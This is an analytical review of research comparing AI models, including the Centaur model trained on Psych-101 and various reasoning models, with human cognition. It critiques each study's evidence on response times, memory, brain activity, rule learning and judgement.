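Binz and colleagues write that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They call it a foundation model of human cognition and report that its internal activity became more similar to people's brain activity after training. They do not claim that it reaches its answers through the same steps as people, and they leave it to future research to turn the model into a unified theory of cognition.

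Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong* that the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim that the published paper tempers. But the ambition remains. Binz told BBC Science Focus that one way to understand cognition is to build models that "artificially reproduce whatever is going on in the human mind".

In the New York Times report *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, the cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack called Centaur the first model to do all these types of tasks "just like a human subject". Nature lists him among the paper's reviewers. In Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the neuroscientist Katherine Storrs said that the paper makes some unjustified sweeping claims but that the data set and model may prove useful in the long run. Binz told Whalen, in *Groundbreaking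 New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, that other researchers needed to validate the model, which his team had made freely available.

### Response times from choice probabilities

Centaur's predictions also track how long people take to choose. Binz and colleagues relied on Hick's law, which says that people respond more slowly when they are more uncertain. They measured the uncertainty in each of Centaur's predictions by its entropy,

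H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability of option j. A 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90–10 prediction has 0.47 bits. The researchers then used entropy to predict nearly four million response times. R² was 0.87 with Centaur's entropies, 0.75 with Llama's and 0.77 with those of the specialised models.

Da Pelo and colleagues point out that entropy contains no information beyond the choice probabilities. This result is therefore not separate evidence about process, even though Centaur's training concentrated on choices. Suppose people split 50–50 on one question and 90–10 on another, and take longer over the first. Any model that reproduces both splits, by whatever process, will have higher entropy on the first question and so predict a slower response. Centaur takes no longer over the first question, because each prediction passes through the same layers.

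The result is still a useful check, against separate data, that Centaur is uncertain on the trials people find difficult, but how much it adds is harder to say. The 0.87 is a "conditional" R², so it includes variation the regression attributes to grouping factors, such as stable differences between participants, as well as to entropy. Centaur's advantage of 0.12 over Llama is therefore more informative than the 0.87, though better predictions of people's choices could explain it.

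### Remembering 256 digits

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur shares some of the most basic human limits. In a memory test, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people typically recall about seven. When prompted to respond very fast, it gave response times of 1 millisecond, which is less time than a signal takes to travel from the eye to the brain.

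Centaur does not have to hold the digits in a limited memory, because they remain in the text it processes. Some documents in Psych-101 record a participant's response time after each choice, and Orr and colleagues emphasise that any time Centaur gives is simply the next predicted token. The 1-millisecond responses therefore show that Centaur will write an impossible time, but they do not measure how quickly it reacts.

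The memory result is more damaging. Psych-101 includes a task in which people try to remember strings of digits, so Centaur was trained on examples of people forgetting them. It seems to have learned what people's responses to ordinary lists look like without acquiring the limit that causes their mistakes. A system with a human-like memory would fail to hold a list of 256 digits even if it had no training on lists that long. The list's difference from the training data might therefore excuse a poor prediction, but it doesn't explain why Centaur lacks the limit.

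Bowers and colleagues also argue that the original tests were not severe enough to show whether Centaur reproduces the experimental effects that matter most to psychological theories. They doubt that the model would teach psychologists much about the mind even if it passed more severe tests.

### Predicting choices without the task

People's choices often follow patterns that have little to do with the task. Suppose someone presses the same button as last time on 80% of trials. A program that knows only this can give a repeat a probability of 0.8, for an average negative log-likelihood of

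−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50.

Guessing between two buttons would score 0.69, so the program does much better without any information about what the buttons do.

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this. They reanalysed Centaur with the task information separated from the history of choices. It still beat specialised models when the text described no psychological task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

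Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. In one of these, participants learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding gave Centaur three altered versions of the text:

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised model |
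|---|---|
| The record of trials, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record of trials, with a false instruction always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the letters that participants had pressed | 2 of 4 |

They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But on all four tasks, Centaur predicted choices significantly better with the full text than with any altered version, so it uses more than the sequence of button presses.

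The first two versions are also weak tests of understanding. The record of trials describes each tree, the points the participant received and the points they would have received by planting it, so a model can infer much of what the instructions say. The false instruction tests obedience, but Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do next. If the record shows a participant repeatedly pressing I despite an order always to press J, a good model should predict that they will keep ignoring the order. The version with only letters is better evidence for a shortcut because it leaves out the trees, gardens and points.

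Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) report contrasting evidence in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*. They tested Centaur on nine published studies in which people read computer code and did tasks such as predicting its output or rating its readability. Centaur's predictions were closer than Llama's to the distribution of human responses. When the researchers removed parts of the text, they found that Centaur depended less than Llama on earlier trials and responses and benefited more from information about the task.

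This result would be hard to explain if training on Psych-101 had taught Centaur only to continue people's patterns of button presses. Both sets of findings may be right, since earlier choices are probably more informative in a long series of similar gambles than in a series of different programs. But Lehmen and colleagues compared Centaur only with Llama, and a model can use a task description well without using it as people do.

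### Producing a whole session

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than producing a realistic series of choices. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two swap after 50 rounds. A program that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds. It will be wrong when a person switches machines, but it then sees the switch and bases its next prediction on the new choice. If the same program plays the game itself, it will keep repeating its own first choice, even after the swap.

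Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play, feeding its own choices back into the text. One test used the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines for either one round or six. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful with six rounds to go, because players can use what they learn in later rounds. Centaur averaged 54.1 points to people's 52.8, and the researchers found that it explored about as much as people did. In the two-step task, its simulated players included model-free learners, model-based learners and mixtures of the two, as human players do.

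Namazova and colleagues obtained worse results in three tasks:

- In the game where the payoffs swap after 50 rounds, some of Centaur's simulated players never changed machines, while others seemed to choose at random. The original Llama predicted choices less well but adapted more convincingly when it played.
- In the horizon task, Centaur's choices did not show the effect of having more rounds left.
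- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to discover a sorting rule, such as colour or shape, that changes without warning. Centaur more often stuck to an old rule than people did, and more often abandoned a correct one.

The payoff game used data from a simple learning program rather than from people, so its result shows a failure to adapt but is only indirect evidence of a difference from humans. Centaur had no training on the card test. The horizon task result is more troubling because Psych-101 includes that task. Binz and colleagues compared total points and an estimate of how much players favoured the less familiar machine, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine as fewer rounds remained. A player can match human scores without making choices in a human-like sequence, which may explain part of the disagreement. It does not explain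 why one group found human-like exploration while the other found no effect of the number of rounds.

Namazova and colleagues object that Centaur does not yet reliably produce human-like sessions. A simulator that did would help researchers plan experiments even if nobody understood it, so they would not require it to work as people do.

### Can general models match Centaur?

In their LAPITHS project, Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether a model needs training on Psych-101 to fit people this well. They gave five general-purpose models a file about the two-step task to consult and compared the models' answers with 300 human decisions, two from each of 150 trials. They also tested two of the models with the current trial's rewards removed from the file.

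| System | Negative log-likelihood | With current rewards withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.688 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | |
| Specialised model | 0.61 | |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | |
| Guessing between two options | 0.693 | |

The scores for Centaur, the specialised model and Llama 3.1 come from the magic-carpet test by Binz and colleagues. Centaur's lead over four of the five general models was significant on an approximate statistical test, but its lead over Llama 4 Maverick was not. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that Centaur's performance is not unique and is comparatively easy to reproduce.

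The last column undermines the second part of that conclusion. For each trial, the file listed where both ships would fly and which aliens would give treasure. Human players don't have this information before choosing, and Centaur received only the results of earlier trials. The general models matched Centaur only when they had the current trial's rewards. Without them, Llama 4 Maverick lost about five-sixths of its advantage over guessing, and GPT-5.1 lost nearly all of it.

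The probabilities are also doubtful. Da Pelo and colleagues could not read them directly from every model, so they estimated them by asking for each decision 150 times and counting how often the answer matched the person's. They did this at a temperature of 0, which is meant to make a model always give its most probable answer. Answers can still vary for technical reasons, but their proportions need not be close to the model's actual probabilities. For example, a model that gives one option a probability of 0.6 should choose it every time at this setting, so its measured probability would be 1. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores and Centaur's are not strictly comparable.

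The experiment does support a narrower point. If a system that looks ahead can reach 0.54, a similar score does not show that a system learns from experience as human players do. It is still unclear how Centaur achieves its own fit.

### Brain activity during the game

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with the brain activity of 94 people who had played the two-step task in a scanner, with cover stories that were not in Psych-101. They fitted regressions on two blocks of the session to predict each person's activity in each brain region from the model's activations, then tested the predictions on a third block. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer compared. They also analyzed data from five people reading 1,000 short sentences, mainly to check that training had not damaged the model's match with brain responses to language. Centaur's average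 advantage in this analysis was only 0.007 and was not significant at any single layer.

Orr and colleagues suggest that the first analysis mainly detects features of the task, much as brain scores for language can reflect simple features of the text. Centaur predicts people's choices better than Llama does, so it probably represents more of what matters in the game, such as whether the last choice earned a reward. Its activations would then predict brain activity better, even if its learning process were no more like a person's.

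Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that high correlations with brain activity are easy to get. They had general models predict values for 14 brain regions at each decision. The average correlations with people's actual values were 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1, while Centaur's best correlation was about 0.37.

These correlations measure different things, and Da Pelo and colleagues accept that they are not comparable. The instructions to the general models included example values, such as 3.39 for a visual region called the occipital fusiform gyrus and 0.68 for the left thalamus. If the visual region is nearly always more active than the thalamus during this game, a model can get a high correlation across regions by repeating the example at every decision. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have reproduced the example's pattern.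 Repeating the example would fail in the analysis of Centaur, which tested whether predictions for a single region rose and fell with its activity over time. Their result is therefore a good reason to distrust correlations across regions, but not to dismiss Centaur's correlations over time.

### A score for cognitive plausibility

LAPITHS also includes a score, from 0 to 1, for how plausible a system is as a model of human cognition. Half of it depends on whether the system's structure follows psychological theory, a quarter on the range of abilities it covers and a quarter on how well it matches human performance. For Centaur on the two-step task, the calculation is

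0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42.

The low first figure reflects four yes-or-no judgements by Da Pelo and colleagues. They judged that Centaur keeps information available between a choice and its outcome, but that its memory lacks human limits, that it does not update its estimates after each outcome, and that it does not plan using knowledge of where the ships fly.

The result with 256 digits supports the judgement about memory limits. The other two judgements are less secure. Da Pelo and colleagues reason that Centaur's parameters do not change during the game and that it has no explicit planning component. But a language model can build up estimates in its activations as it processes a session, without changing its parameters. Finding out whether Centaur does this would require examining its internal workings, which LAPITHS did not do. The same formula would give about 0.59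 if research showed that Centaur plans, and 0.75 if it also showed that Centaur updates its estimates.

Da Pelo and colleagues varied the weights by 30% and got scores from 0.32 to 0.51. They did not vary the yes-or-no judgements, which affect the score more. The score therefore summarizes their view of Centaur's process rather than providing independent evidence for that view.

### Finding gaps in theories

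Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong". They argue that its main problem is that it proposes no mechanism of thought, which better predictions would not fix. They contrast it with ACT-R, a long-standing computer model of the mind with explicit components such as memory. ACT-R rules out some results, such as memories that become easier to recall the longer they go unused, whereas researchers could train a model like Centaur to reproduce even that pattern. And if Centaur's predictions failed, nobody would know whether the cause was the data, the training method, the architecture or some of the 70 billion parameters.

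This objection applies more strongly to the training method than to the finished model, which does make predictions that could fail. In one experiment, for example, participants had to guess the moves of either people or an artificial agent in simple economic games. Centaur guessed 64% of the human moves but only 35% of the artificial ones, reproducing a difference that the original study had found in people. The 64% figure comes from this experiment alone, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* presents it as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments. Orr and colleagues are right, however, that such successes do not establish which mechanism produced the human pattern. They add that the original experiments often used pictures and time limits, and that nobody has checked whether people would behave the same way with the text versions given to Centaur.

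Binz and colleagues' best answer is that Centaur can help psychologists improve theories that do propose a mechanism. They demonstrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, had rated each product positively or negatively. Given the data, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most accurate expert.

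This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study. It scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5. The difference showed that people's choices had a predictable pattern that the rule did not capture. Binz and colleagues inspected the ten choices on which Centaur's advantage was largest. In all ten, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a better expert. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and favouring better experts. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and people can read its formula.

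This is useful to psychologists because a poor fit alone does not show whether the remaining errors are noise or a sign of something missing from the theory. Lehmen and colleagues cite later work in which Binz and colleagues use Centaur to refine other interpretable models in the same way. According to Bernstein Network, a computational neuroscience organisation, the researchers plan to look more closely at what happens inside Centaur.

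The product experiment also shows how a theory found in this way can leave the process undecided. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb instead of weighting each rating and adding them up. Their new model gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 under one rule and equal weights of 1 under the other, then averages the two results. If the first rule counts for 90% of the average, the combined weights are

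0.9 × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + 0.1 × (1, 1, 1, 1) = (1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125).

Someone who added up the ratings with these four weights, without using any rules of thumb, would make exactly the same choices. Binz and colleagues had tested the adding strategy only with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their data are evidence against those weights, but not against the idea that people weight the ratings and add them up.

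## Behavioural experiments that can tell processes apart

In the product experiment, adding up weighted ratings and combining two rules of thumb predicted the same choices, so they could not be told apart. To decide between such accounts, an experimenter has to find a condition in which they predict different behaviour. Psychologists have looked for such differences in response times, the effects of brain injury, mistakes and reactions to a change of wording, but all of these can mislead.

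### Adding up delays

Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factors method in 1969. It applies to tasks that people carry out in stages, each starting when the previous one ends, so that the total time is the sum of the stage times. If two manipulations lengthen different stages, their delays should add up. If both affect the same stage, the combined delay will usually be more or less than the sum of their separate delays.

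Suppose someone sees a digit and has to say whether it is among those they memorised. The experimenter can blur the digit or lengthen the memorised list. Perhaps people first clean up the blurred image, which takes 60 milliseconds, and then compare the result with each memorised digit. Or perhaps they compare the blurred image as it is, which adds 30 milliseconds to every comparison. If a normal comparison takes 40 milliseconds, the response times might be:

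| Digits memorised | Clear digit | Blurred, cleaned up once | Blurred, compared as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 560 | 560 |
| 4 | 580 | 640 | 700 |

The two accounts make the same prediction for two digits, but their predictions for four digits differ by 60 milliseconds. Sternberg's results with practised participants were close to the additive pattern, which favours a separate clean-up stage.

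Separate stages produce delays that add up, but other kinds of system can produce them too. In 1979 the psychologist James McClelland described a system whose delays can come close to adding up, even though every process continuously passes on partial results and no stage waits for another to finish.

People also choose how careful to be. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (2025) notes that people generally do better when they have more time. Many psychologists model a decision as a random walk towards a boundary, and moving the boundary further away makes the same process slower and more accurate. Someone who takes 450 milliseconds and is right 85% of the time may therefore be using the same process as someone who takes 600 milliseconds and is right 97% of the time.

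### Injuries that spare an ability

After brain surgery in 1953, a patient known as H.M. could repeat a short string of digits but could no longer form lasting memories of new events. This dissociation suggests that the two abilities depend on different processes, but they could also depend on different amounts of the same resource. If forming lasting memories needed 70 units of it and repeating digits needed 40, an injury that left 50 units would destroy the first ability and spare the second.

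Losing that resource could not produce the opposite pattern, so psychologists look for a patient who shows that pattern. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described K.F., who could repeat only a digit or two but learned new material normally. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation, which a single shared resource cannot explain.

Even a double dissociation does not show that the mind has a separate module for each ability. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged a neural network that had learned to read words. Damage to one set of connections impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse, although neither set was reserved for one kind of word.

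### Errors that give away the method

A child who answers 26 to 58 − 32 may have subtracted properly, or may have taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The problem 52 − 38 separates the two methods, because the correct answer is 14 and the faulty method gives 26 again. Because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, errors are often more informative about the method than correct answers are.

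*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) used 150 puzzles that tempt people into a particular mistake. In one, a colony doubles in size every day and reaches its full size after 60 days, and the question is when it was half that size. The correct answer is 59 days, but people are tempted to halve the total and answer 30. Early and small models, up to a version of GPT-3 called curie, mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting, such as GPT-1's "a lot". Later models began to make the human mistake, but it largely disappeared with ChatGPT, released in late 2022. Only some language models, therefore, erred as people do on these puzzles.

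The 30-day answer also has more than one possible cause. A person may reach it by halving 60, while a model may have learned from discussions of similar puzzles that half the total is the usual reply.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested whether language models make the same errors as people when reasoning about causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain and, independently, a 50% chance that a sprinkler is on, and either is sure to wet the grass. Wet grass raises the probability of rain to 0.5 / 0.75, or 67%. Learning that the sprinkler was on should bring it back to 50%, since the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. People tend to lower their estimates too little. Most of the models tested did not share this bias and reasoned more by rule than people did.

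### Changing the content but not the logic

In the Wason selection task, people see four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7, and are given the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. They have to choose the cards that could show the rule to be false. Only A and 7 could, but people often choose A and 4. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be old enough, and the cards show drinks and ages, most people choose correctly. A process that used only the logical form of the rule would do equally well on both versions.

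*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) found that models, like people, are sensitive to a problem's content. But large models generally did better than people on the Wason task and made somewhat different errors.

Critics of language models often cite such errors as evidence that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, point out that this argument assumes people reason from abstract principles and don't make the same errors. If people do make them, the errors are not evidence that models match patterns while people reason.

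It is also hard to change only one thing between versions of a task. The drinking rule is more familiar than the card rule, it concerns what people may do rather than what is true, and it leads participants to look for cheats. Psychologists have argued for decades about which of these differences matters. Two systems could both do better on the drinking version than on the card version, one because the rule is familiar and the other because it involves cheating.

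### Reasoning tokens and thinking time

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, November 2025) compared how long people spend on a problem with how many tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers. Reasoning models learn, through rewards for correct answers, to work through a problem in text first. The main model was DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers counted tokens because the time a model takes depends more on the computer it runs on than on how much work it does. They used seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles about how one coloured grid turns into another.

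*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that models' token counts and people's response times correlated at 0.57 on average within a kind of problem and at 0.97 across kinds. The 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence of a shared process because it compares only the averages for a handful of tasks, and almost any system that works in steps needs fewer steps for a short sum than for a grid puzzle. To match people within a task, a model has to write more on the particular problems that take people longer.

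Part of that match could come from the length of the problems, since a long problem takes longer to read and may prompt a longer answer. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for length in a test of 120 people and eight open models. Each of the 160 items gave two events in a short story and asked which of two explanations better connected them. Problem length correlated with people's response times at 0.67. With length held constant, every model's token counts still correlated with those response times, at 0.20 to 0.55, so length cannot explain the whole match.

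DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) had the lowest correlation. It was not trained as a reasoning model, and Arthur simply told it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.33, but the difference between the two models was not statistically reliable, so the experiment does not show whether training in reasoning produces the match.

Arthur argues that these items have no formal markers of difficulty, so a model could not have learned which ones usually come with long solutions. But the items could still be hard for almost any system. People answered 82.5% correctly on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and only 47.8% on items it got wrong. If two explanations are almost equally plausible, quite different solvers may hesitate and often choose the wrong one.

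Vankov and colleagues tested whether the model needs the reasoning tokens. They varied the length of the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, produced on six of the tasks, and in one condition they removed it completely. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. They suggest that the model writes more on hard problems because those came with longer solutions in its training data, not because it has to do more work.

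Two findings in Hu and Wang's paper weaken this case. The reasoning-effort setting of gpt-oss-120b hardly changes the length of its reasoning on arithmetic, so on those problems only the no-reasoning condition is much of a test. Hu and Wang also cite an earlier study of models trained to imitate a reasoning model's written solutions. The imitators' token counts matched human response times much less well than the original's did (an average correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.64). If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough to produce the match, the imitators should have come closer.

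Hu and Wang varied the same setting in gpt-oss-120b and its smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. The correlations with human times stayed almost the same, and they argue that coincidental correlations would not have persisted. But token counts also changed little, so there was little reason for the correlations to change.

Their comparisons within arithmetic are more informative. A carry makes a sum harder without making it longer, as in 27 + 35 compared with 22 + 35. Carries significantly slowed people on sums in numerals but not on sums in words, and gpt-oss-120b's token counts showed the same pattern. The model therefore does not pad every answer equally. The results are weaker evidence that people and the model respond to the format in the same way, because the effect of a carry could be significant for numerals and not for words even if it were about the same size in both. A model that had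 learned from worked solutions in which people write out the carry would also use extra tokens on sums with carries.

Sternberg's method suggests a stricter comparison that combines the sources of difficulty Hu and Wang looked at separately. Researchers could test whether the delays for a carry and for a third number add up in people, and whether the extra tokens add up in models. They would have to use the original times and token counts, not the logarithms used in both Hu and Wang's study and Arthur's. Logarithms turn products into sums, so effects that multiply the original times add up on a logarithmic scale. The additive times in the earlier table, 500, 560, 580 and 640, are no longer additive when converted to logarithms.

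Hu and Wang report that de Varda and colleagues, in replies to their critics, defend the match as an empirical regularity at the "rational" level and do not claim a shared algorithm. Their claim is that people and models both do more processing on problems that require more. The evidence supports this claim fairly well, and the claim would hold even if the model's written reasoning did not faithfully describe its computation.

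### Gathering evidence and using it

Most tests of decision-making give a single score for both finding useful evidence and drawing the right conclusion from it. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that measures the two separately. A player sees four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. Three show red half the time, and the fourth is biased and shows red 90% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, and presses earn nothing.

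Bayes' rule gives the best final answer from whatever evidence a player has gathered. Suppose button A has shown red three times, B has shown red once and green once, and the player has not tried C or D. The biased button is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as an ordinary one to show red, and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times as likely to show green. The buttons' weights are therefore

A: 1.8³ = 5.83

B: 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

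C and D: 1 each.

The probability that A is the biased button is 5.83 / 8.19, or 71%.

This lets the researchers calculate how often a player would have won with the same presses but a perfect final decision. The gap between that figure and the player's actual success is the inference loss. The gap between that figure and the success of a near-optimal program, which also chooses its presses well, is the sampling loss. Two players can have the same score for opposite reasons, as in this invented example:

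| | Near-optimal program | Player's presses, perfect decision | Actual success | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 75% | 71% | 61% | 4 points | 10 points |
| Player 2 | 75% | 64% | 61% | 11 points | 3 points |

Forty-six people played 100 games each and named the right button about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model, GPT-5 mini (August 2025), did about as well. Other 2025 models tested included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strongest reasoning models used evidence as well as people did, and sometimes better. They came close to, but did not match, the lower three-quarters of the human players at gathering evidence, and the top quarter did substantially better than any model.

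This difference would not have shown up in an overall score. The results show that people and models with equal success do not play the whole game in the same way. Letting a model reason for longer also greatly improved its use of evidence but only modestly improved its gathering of evidence. This is a single dissociation, so it may arise simply because gathering evidence is the harder half of the game for a language model.

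Guiomar, Torre and colleagues then fitted a model of the decision process to each player. After every press, the evidence held in memory changes from hₜ₋₁ to

hₜ = (1 − β)hₜ₋₁ + Δhₜ,

where Δhₜ is the evidence from the latest press. If β is 0, all presses count equally. If it is 0.2, a press from three rounds earlier counts about half as much as the latest one, since 0.8³ = 0.51. If it is negative, early presses count for more, and the player is slow to give up a first impression. Other parameters describe how closely choices follow the evidence, whether the player has favourite buttons and how well the player avoids unavailable ones.

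Simulated players with the fitted values reproduced the main features of the human and model data. Longer reasoning moved models closer to skilled people in memory and in how decisively they used the evidence. In this game, the best reasoning models resembled people more than did Llama models that Binz and colleagues had trained on human choices.

Different processes can still produce similar parameters. A player could add 1 point for every red and subtract 3 for every green, then name the button with the most points, without calculating any probabilities. Bayes' rule gives a green about 2.7 times the weight of a red, so this player would nearly always make the same final choice as someone using the rule, and would have much the same fitted values.

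### Learning what "wudsy" means

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared how people and models learn over a series of examples. In the original human experiment, people saw up to five shapes at a time and had to pick out the "wudsy" ones. They then learned which choices were right and saw another set. The hidden rule might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both" or "the only medium-sized object in its set". Loo and colleagues gave language models the same task in words.

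The main competing model was a Bayesian one that starts with logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not", builds candidate rules from them and keeps those that best fit the examples. Until then, models of this kind had matched human learning best. Loo and colleagues reasoned that if a language model matched human learning at least as well while inferring different rules, it would offer a new theory of the process, not just another implementation of the old one.

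The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* reports that on rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", people were right 93.2% of the time in the last quarter of trials, compared with 90.8% for GPT-4 (2023) and 96.9% for Google's Gemma-7B (2024). After the researchers trained Gemma on some of the human responses, it explained 84.8% of the variance in responses to lists of examples it had not seen, significantly more than the Bayesian model.

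The tuned Gemma's accuracy also rose and fell at many of the same points as people's. This is harder to achieve than a matching final score, but the examples may cause some of the dips. If the first wudsy objects are all blue triangles, a learner may settle on "triangle" and then fail on the first blue circle. Any learner that keeps a best guess and revises it, as the Bayesian model does, could make that mistake.

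In another experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule before labelling new objects. Its stated rule was exactly right 44.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model, and it often wrote long chains of "and" and "or" where a short general rule would do. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not doing the same thing as the Bayesian model. It is less clear whether GPT-4 was doing what people do, because the close fit to human responses came from Gemma after training on such responses. GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time on the simpler rules, but it may have used the rule it had just written instead of whatever it would otherwise have relied on.

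Scientists not involved in the study interpreted it differently. In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, David Badre said the results suggest "similar underlying computations" and more than a simulation of human decisions. Jake Russin pointed out that training on human language rewards models for imitating people, which makes it hard to tell imitation from shared principles.

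The study does weaken the claim that learning such rules requires built-in logical operators. Similarly, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback connections may not be necessary for a visual task that researchers had thought required them. But people may still use a mechanism that a task does not require.

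### Judging the news

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared how six language models, experts and non-experts rated the reliability of news outlets. Models and non-experts followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, retrieving content and justifying a rating. The models often agreed with the experts, but their criteria differed consistently from people's. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on word associations and statistical expectations instead of reasoning about context.

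The conclusion that the processes differ is also inferred from behaviour, so it needs the same scrutiny as a claim that they match. The criteria a rater gives are an output too, and may not be what determined the rating. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality and denied that position had any effect. Whether two raters name the same criteria therefore doesn't establish whether they respond to the same features of a page.

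The study does show that models and people differ in at least one observable way when they go through the procedure. Researchers could test the suggested explanation more directly by replacing an article's alarming words with neutral ones while keeping its claims the same. A rater that relies on word associations should then trust the outlet more, while one that checks the claims should not.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue more broadly that people and models form judgements in deeply different ways even when their outputs match. They identify seven "fault lines", in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and values. Some of these start from known differences in input. For example, a person can hear a threat in someone's voice, while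 a model that reads a transcript has only the words. Such differences are a good reason to consider a shared process less likely before running any behavioural test.

Their argument from the way models write is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe token-by-token sampling as a random walk on a graph of tokens, and conclude that models complete patterns and do not form beliefs. But the probabilities depend on all of the preceding text, so the graph would need a separate point for every possible text. This description also leaves out how the model calculates the probabilities, which is the process in dispute. In principle, one could describe a person's typing the same way, by giving the probability of each next word, and this would not show that the person has no beliefs.

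Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that larger models estimate token probabilities better without changing the underlying computation. That may be true, but it does not follow from describing text generation as a walk. A model could get better at predicting text by storing more phrases or by learning to work out what a text describes, and in either case it would still write by sampling tokens.

### When a mismatch misleads

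The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, or what speakers know about their language, from performance, or how they use that knowledge on a given occasion. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to people and machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Two systems may share an ability and still behave differently because one has less memory, receives its input in another form or misunderstands the instructions. Firestone recommended that researchers put similar limits on both systems before comparing them.

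Whether people or models score higher can depend on such limits. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026) repeated a test of understanding tricky statements. People had done fairly well on it, but only when they could look back and forth between the statements and the question. When the researchers made rereading harder, people's accuracy fell below that of several models. The models' scores also depended on the measure. Llama-2-70B (2023) scored perfectly when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers.

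Several of the mismatches above may have arisen because people and models were not doing quite the same task. In the Wason experiment, people clicked cards one at a time and could change their minds, while models had to name both cards at once. In the button game, the screen stopped people from pressing unavailable buttons, but models had to keep track of them in text, and they made invalid choices more often while gathering evidence. In the study of causal reasoning, people seemed to allow for causes that the problem did not mention, so they may have reasoned well about a slightly different problem from the one the models solved.

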